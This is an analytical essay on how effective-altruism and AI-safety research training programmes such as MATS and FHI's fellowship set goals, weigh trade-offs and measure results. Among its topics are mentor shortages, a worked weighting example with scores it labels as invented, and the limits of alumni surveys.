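Shlegeris was doubtful about outsiders, as he couldn't immediately think of any whom EAs had got to do very useful research. He thought the movement would first need problems defined clearly enough to hand over. But Zhang's route has an advantage if mentors are the scarce resource, though neither of them mentioned it. An established researcher who changes topic may be able to supervise others within a year or so, while a new graduate will need supervision for several years.

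### What employers said, and what anyone has counted

The newer evidence consists mostly of impressions. It comes from AI safety, so it cannot show what research on animal welfare or global health lacks.

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He described the results as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. The main complaint was the same as Shlegeris's, that too few senior people could supervise juniors, even where there was money to hire them. Organisations therefore wanted people who could work with almost no supervision from the start. Some larger employers could supervise more staff but had internal limits on headcount.

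Teichman also connects the mentor shortage to vetting. An employer with little supervision to spare cannot risk a bad hire, so it relies on having worked with the candidate or on a reference from someone whose judgement it knows. Some interviewees found that three-month fellowships were often too short to show who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could try out four or five times as many people. More mentors would therefore make vetting easier, because a bad hire would do less harm and more people could write trusted references.

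MATS runs fellowships and asked for donations in the same post, so it has an interest in a finding that makes fellowships important. But the finding fits what people with other interests said in 2021.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) may look like independent confirmation, but it is mainly a review of existing posts. Its author had been around the field for four months and warned that the review relied heavily on a few sources, MATS among them. Two of its figures need particular care:

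- **2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026.** Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, gave the same range in April. Neither source shows a count, so this may be one estimate repeated. It could also count some people twice, since fellows often attend more than one programme.
- **Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.** This comes from the review author's own unpublished research. The best published count is higher: MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, or 5.7%. The two can both be true, but "below 3%" should not stand for the whole field.

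MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows that summer. At that ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentors, and Kairos and Constellation estimate that the whole field has a few thousand researchers. Other programmes presumably give each mentor more fellows or offer less supervision.

Nearly 1,200 MATS applicants passed the first check but did not reach the mentors, because MATS used scores from a language model to cut the pool to a size the mentors could review. Mentors ranked 189 of the remaining 804. Of those ranked, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The waiting list is the clearest sign that MATS had too few places. The language-model cut shows how little time mentors had for vetting, but nobody knows how many good researchers it removed.

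The review's author reported that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If so, a shortage of mentors is not the only limit even now. Either suitable applicants are scarcer than the application numbers suggest, as Shlegeris thought, or programmes are failing to recognise them, as Aird would suspect.

### Research managers and generalists

Aird put organisations and grantmaking capacity near the top of his ranking, and recent reports describe shortages of the staff needed for both. The review describes research managers, who supervise and support other people's research, as particularly hard to find. They don't need to be great researchers, so someone with middling research talent might do more good as a research manager than by writing papers. The review also cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people in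 the world make grants in AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. This is better evidence for Aird's decision to rank grantmaking capacity third than anything he had in 2021.

Kairos and Constellation went further and called generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders, the field's binding constraint. They counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows expected in 2026, and more than twenty for research. They also said that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements.

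The count of fellowships is easier to check than the claim about vacancies, which rests on their experience and anecdotes from other organisations. They were also advertising a new residency for generalists. The requirements include strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which rule out most experienced managers. A reader of the review made a similar objection to its claim that hardly any pools of experienced "fieldbuilders" exist outside the community. Environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades. Employers' requirements may therefore cause some of the shortage, and teaching an experienced organiser about AI could be quicker than waiting for a young AI specialist to learn to run things.

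Programmes are starting to respond. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn fellowship and moved to three fellowships a year.

### AI agents and the demand for juniors

Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI agents took over more of it. Experienced engineers were getting much more from these tools because they could see when an agent had designed something badly. Juniors often accepted the agent's code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can devise new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, though they still mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on existing ones.

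These are employers' forecasts, not counts of lost jobs. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, the reply was that MATS had not explicitly assessed it. Agents have also improved a lot since the interviews, so the change may come sooner than the interviewees expected.

If it does come, Aird's low ranking for simply adding juniors will look even better. But it could also worsen the shortage of mentors later. Today's senior researchers learned to judge good work partly by doing the junior work that agents are taking over, so a field that stops hiring juniors will need another way to train supervisors.

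## Using the goals to design and judge a programme

Aird gave no instructions for using his list, but he expected people to come up with different projects, and run them differently, depending on which goals they put first. That implies a procedure with roughly four steps:

1. List the goals that apply to the project.
2. Decide how much weight each one deserves.
3. Compare possible designs by how well they would serve those goals.
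4. Afterwards, check the results against the same goals.

The order of the steps matters because an organiser who sets the weights after seeing the results can nearly always find one of the thirteen goals on which the programme did well. The interviews and surveys that Aird recommended would help most at the third step, where organisers would otherwise be guessing.

The weighting is necessary because the goals can conflict, and Aird gave two examples. The first is that the more an organiser cares about learning about the intervention, the more they should try different projects, vary the details, gather data and publish what they find. But some experiments go badly for the people taking part. FHI's 2020 fellowship was remote, and its organisers tried out a default online office for a day, then kept it for the rest of the programme. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports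 that fellows gave it 0.06 on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable), and that it hampered their own more energetic attempts to set up something better. The experiment left those fellows worse off, to the benefit of whoever read the review and ran the next remote fellowship.

### Three questions about how participants work

For research training programmes, Aird thought three related design questions were important:

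- Should participants choose their own projects, or follow other people's decisions and recommendations?
- Should they carry out whole projects, or do parts of someone else's, such as finding the literature on a question?
- Should they take on a fresh question, or one close to their mentor's current work?

Aird originally thought that participants should choose a fresh question and do the whole project themselves if the goal was to build skills, test fit or gain credible signals, but should work less independently if the goal was direct impact. This is intuitive, since a paper that someone planned and wrote alone is good evidence of what they can do, and a mentor usually knows better than a participant which work would be useful.

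Aird changed his mind after more thought, some comments on his draft, and a call with the research assistant of someone he considered a great researcher. He moved the example from the post to a comment, where he said the answers would vary a lot with the specifics. A mentor who delegates a task needs the result and will use it, so the participant may get more and better feedback than on their own project, and feedback builds skills. The same probably applies to signals, because a mentor who has relied on somebody's work can vouch for it with some confidence.

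One FHI fellow took on a project that the mentor would otherwise have wanted to do. The organisers valued the fellow's time at slightly less than the same amount of the mentor's time, and the fellow extended the paper after the programme. In this one case, direct impact and training don't seem to have conflicted.

The FHI organisers thought six weeks was slightly too short for a research project but long enough to achieve much of what they wanted from the programme: better career plans, wider networks, and more knowledge and skill. Fellows attributed between 14% and 17% of the value to each of the six weeks, so the benefits hadn't declined much by the end. The organisers advised their successors to seriously consider a longer programme, though they weren't sure it would be worth it. The case for more weeks would have been much stronger if they had mainly wanted finished papers.

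### A worked comparison with invented scores

Aird's other illustration compares guiding students towards high-priority thesis topics with guiding them towards excellent supervisors and general research training, even if those supervisors work on less relevant topics. Aird thought that an organiser who gave more weight to direct impact, and to awareness of and inclination towards EA, would typically favour guidance on topics, while one who gave more weight to skills would favour the supervisors.

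He attached no numbers to this. The scores below, out of ten, are invented to show how the weighting works.

| Goal | Design A: high-priority topics | Design B: excellent supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 4 | 8 |
| Awareness and inclination | 7 | 3 |
| Direct impact | 6 | 2 |

Let *w* be the weight on skills, and split the remaining 1 − *w* equally between the other two goals. The totals are:

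A = 4*w* + (7 + 6)(1 − *w*)/2 = 6.5 − 2.5*w*

B = 8*w* + (3 + 2)(1 − *w*)/2 = 2.5 + 5.5*w*

B wins only if 8*w* is greater than 4, so *w* must exceed 0.5, which means skills must carry more weight than the other two goals combined. This is true however the organiser divides the remaining weight, because B leads by four points on skills and A leads by four on each of the other goals.

The threshold is sensitive to the scores. If B deserved 7 for skills, *w* would have to exceed about 0.57, and if it deserved 9, about 0.44. Few organisers could say confidently whether a supervisor deserves a 7 or a 9, so anyone whose weight on skills falls between about 0.44 and 0.57 should treat the comparison as a tie and look for better information about the supervisors.

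Aird warned of double-counting, and even a little can change which option scores higher. At *w* = 0.4, A leads B by 5.5 to 4.7. Suppose B's students will also probably get a strong reference from their supervisor, which the organiser values at half a point on B's total. Counted once, the reference brings B to 5.2, still behind A. But a supervisor who will vouch for a student fits under both network-building and credible signals. If the organiser adds half a point under each, B reaches 5.7 and overtakes A. Organisers can avoid this by listing the benefits first and assigning each to a single goal.

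The totals also leave out staff time. FHI's organisers estimated how long staff and mentors had spent on their fellowship, and their estimates add up to 700 to 760 hours for 27 fellows, or about 26 to 28 hours per fellow. If the invented scores are proportional to the good done, A's lead at *w* = 0.4 disappears once B takes about 15% less staff time per student. B could plausibly do that if its supervisors are professors whose universities already pay them to supervise.

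### Training outside the movement

In *Improving EAs’ use of non-EA options for research training, credentials, testing fit* (September 2021), Aird set out the case for and against sending people to universities, think tanks, governments and companies for training. He ranked this among the five to ten most important ways to improve the pipeline.

Many outside institutions are older, more experienced and better funded than anything in EA. There are also far more of them, so the best would be better even if the average quality were the same, and the top professors in a field are rarely EAs. Employers and funders outside EA are more likely to recognise credentials from these institutions. Outside institutions also use less of senior EA researchers' time, which matters a great deal if mentors are as scarce as Shlegeris and others thought.

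On the other hand, it can be hard to find a PhD supervisor for some high-priority questions, partly because few academics are experts on them and top journals are less likely to publish the results. Students may also get less practice in habits that EA organisations value, such as thinking in probabilities. A PhD is a slow way to test fit, since it often means sticking with a narrow topic for years, and a mostly finished PhD is a much weaker credential than a completed one. Aird believed that at least some people who hire for EA research roles would learn more about a candidate from high-quality blog-style research than from a completed PhD, unless the PhD was especially relevant. He also thought people trained elsewhere may be more prone to "value drift", a gradual change in what they care about.

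Aird didn't think either route was clearly better on average, and suggested comparing them for particular types of people and career plans. His most practical proposal was a list of PhD supervisors who work on high-priority topics or are flexible about what their students study. He thought a useful first version would take a few days to make.

He also suggested paying for EAs to work at prestigious think tanks. He had heard that some would accept money for a specific person to work on a specific topic, and thought their researchers had more freedom than academics over what they wrote. A reader called Locke_USA liked the general idea but corrected him on both points. Think tank researchers face fewer demands from journals, but their work has to look relevant to policy, which Locke_USA guessed more than 75% of EA researchers would find hard. Reputable think tanks also worry about appearing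 to be "bought", so many would turn away somebody who arrived with a funder's money and topic. It is easier to join one that already works on the subject, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative does on nuclear proliferation. Locke_USA was describing the American system and said that other countries might differ. Judged against Aird's list of goals, the think tank route still offers skills and credentials, but an organiser who was counting on direct impact should lower that score.

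### How failure showed up in Aird's own directory

*A central directory for open research questions* (Aird, April 2020) collected dozens of lists of questions that EAs had said were worth investigating. The post was popular, with 163 points on the Forum, but there were doubts from the start about whether anyone would use it. Aaron Gertler of the Centre for Effective Altruism had told Aird he wasn't sure how often people looked at such lists when choosing what to research. The morning after it was posted, Edo Arad, who had compiled one of the lists, said nobody had contacted him to take on any of its projects. He had also gone through the list in person with people who wanted a research project, with very limited success. He thought people found it hard to motivate themselves to work alone on someone else's problems.

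In December 2021, Aird reviewed his post. He still thought it was useful, but he knew of no case where he was sure someone had used it to pick a project and then finished that project. It had substantially influenced two other well-received collections of questions, but he knew of no clear sign of impact from those either. He found this "kinda surprising and sad". He had drafted a proposal for a central database of questions that anyone could edit, but decided not to publish it or encourage people to work on the idea. He had turned instead to providing more good mentorship through training programmes, expanding research organisations, and sharing advice on research and management.

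Nuño Sempere had made a more formal prediction about a project of this kind. On 3 June 2021, he told an unnamed person that their database had a 70% chance of failing, though he said he had made the number up in under fifteen minutes. He wrote this in *Negative thoughts on a proposal for a database of project ideas*, under the account NegativeNuno (2021), which he used for critical comments. His reasons are more useful than the number because he had tried something similar. He first recruited about ten volunteers, then collected small projects for them and estimated the impact of each. All but one volunteer dropped out, and the last eventually did too. If he tried again, he would get an existing group to commit firmly to a set number of hours and build a small list for them.

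Sempere also proposed a test that an organiser could adopt before starting, which is whether people spend more time working on projects from the database than its creator spent building it. He said he would be fairly surprised if they did. A website that doesn't pass this test has failed on direct impact, even if its readers like it.

A project like this can fail without anyone noticing, because no cohort complains, the page stays up, and people go on recommending it. It can also help people without its author hearing about it. Nearly six weeks after Aird's self-review, a researcher, Peter Slattery, commented that he returned to the directory from time to time to guide what he researched next, and that it may have helped bring about "a lot of good outcomes". He named no finished project, so Aird's conclusion probably stands. But Aird heard about this only because Slattery happened to write.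 He would have learned more, and sooner, by asking readers each year what they had started and finished.

### What two programmes measured

People who run training programmes at least know who took part. The FHI review covers 27 fellows and combines feedback forms with the impressions of the organisers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch. The other example is a survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 people chose to answer. The results appear in an analysis of fellow selection (MATS, 2026). The analysis names no author, but someone at MATS, or working for it, presumably wrote it, because it uses the programme's application records and recommends changes to the next selection round.

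| Aird's goal | FHI fellowship, 2020 | MATS alumni, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 8 fellows gained significant research skills | 32 credited better research or technical skills |
| Network-building | The median fellow gained 6 people to ask for advice, on top of 5 | 24 credited professional connections |
| Testing fit | 2 turned against research careers | Not reported |
| Credible signals of fit | Mentors revised their view of how promising 9 fellows were | 30 credited a stronger résumé, 21 a mentor's reference |
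| Career planning | Workshop rated 1.25 on the scale from −1 to 2 | Not reported |
| Learning about the intervention | Ratings for each part of the programme | Which kinds of help alumni credited |
| Mentor and manager training | Mentors gave 3.5 out of 5 for having learned a lot about mentoring | Not reported |
| Getting resources | At least 10 more people would probably have mentored | Not reported |
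| Direct impact | A list of papers and drafts | Share of alumni with a publication |
| Awareness and inclination | 4 became likelier to work on longtermist topics | Not reported |
| Diversity | Not reported | Not reported |
| Enjoyment | Fellows gave 8.89 out of 10 for recommending it to a friend | Not reported |
| Avoiding downside risks | 4 said it contributed to mental health difficulties | Not reported |

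FHI's organisers covered far more of the list. Their main aim was to help young people do better things, from a longtermist perspective, than they otherwise would have, so they reasonably put careers, networks and skills ahead of papers. They concluded that the fellowship was "pretty clearly net positive" but not clearly an outstanding success. They had offered no anonymous way to give feedback, and expected this to have made the results look better than they should.

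Their experience suggests a risk in having many goals. The programme had contributed to four fellows' difficulties, and two of those fellows blamed open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success. The organisers had told fellows on arrival that several outcomes would count as success, and later wished they had told them earlier. An organiser who has weighted the goals should therefore tell participants the weights before they start.

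In the MATS analyst's table of what helped alumni, skills come first, with 32 mentions. The analyst nevertheless concluded that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni named skills less often. That holds only if one adds résumés, connections and references together, which gives 75 mentions. But the listed answers add up to 126, more than the number of respondents, so at least some people gave several. This is the double-counting that Aird warned about, because someone who credited all three would count three times for what may have been one helpful mentor.

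Among respondents from the most recent cohort, 94% reported working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Both can be true only if nearly everyone counted a lab as a safety organisation, so the figures are weak evidence of where alumni work. Publication rates fall from 70% in the earliest cohort in the table to 33% in the latest, but the latest had much less time to publish. The analyst counted blank answers as "no", which lowers the rates, but people who answer voluntary surveys tend to be enthusiastic, which raises them. The analyst recommended treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

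### What would have happened anyway

Neither source shows what participants would have done without the programme. FHI's organisers asked fellows to rate the fellowship against what they would otherwise have done, and the average was 8.58 out of 10. But fellows had to imagine the alternative, and the organisers noted that the pandemic had left many of them with less to give up in the summer of 2020. The same programme might have scored lower in an ordinary year. The organisers planned to survey fellows again after six months and perhaps after two years, which would show whether the benefits lasted but not whether the fellowship caused them. The MATS survey has the same weakness because it asked alumni what they credited.

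Evaluators of job training have long known that estimates made without random assignment often differ substantially from the results of randomised trials (*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, 2026). Chetty and Fogel, who wrote that paper, developed a method that cuts the typical error by 60% compared with older statistical models, but it relies on large samples and rich data about each person, which a fellowship with 27 participants doesn't have.

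Fellowships can compare their participants with rejected applicants, but none of the seventeen programmes covered in the critique *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* had published such a comparison. Its author, Laura Thomas-Walters, proposed comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who are probably about as good, and checking eighteen months later who works full-time on AI safety. Programmes already have the applicants' scores, and much of the other data needed is public.

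MATS's data give some support to her assumption. In three cohorts, information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. These figures cover only people who got in, but they suggest that small differences in application scores are a poor guide to how mentors will rate fellows.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a stronger proposal, to admit good applicants by lottery. He said mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best would refuse to work with people picked at random. Thomas-Walters replied that her design needs no lottery because it uses past admissions decisions. However, most cohorts are so small that several programmes would have to pool their data. The design also measures the effect only on borderline applicants, but a commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, said its programme existed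 mostly for the best three people in a group of fifteen. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If she is right, programmes make the most difference to borderline applicants, but nobody has tested this.

Even a good comparison of applicants does not show whether the job would otherwise have gone to somebody equally good. Only employers can answer that, so Thomas-Walters suggested asking them, when they hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied. She agreed with another reader that a programme might save employers time in finding and assessing people even if it changed nobody's career. Aird counted this saved time as part of the value of credible signals, but surveys of alumni will not measure it.
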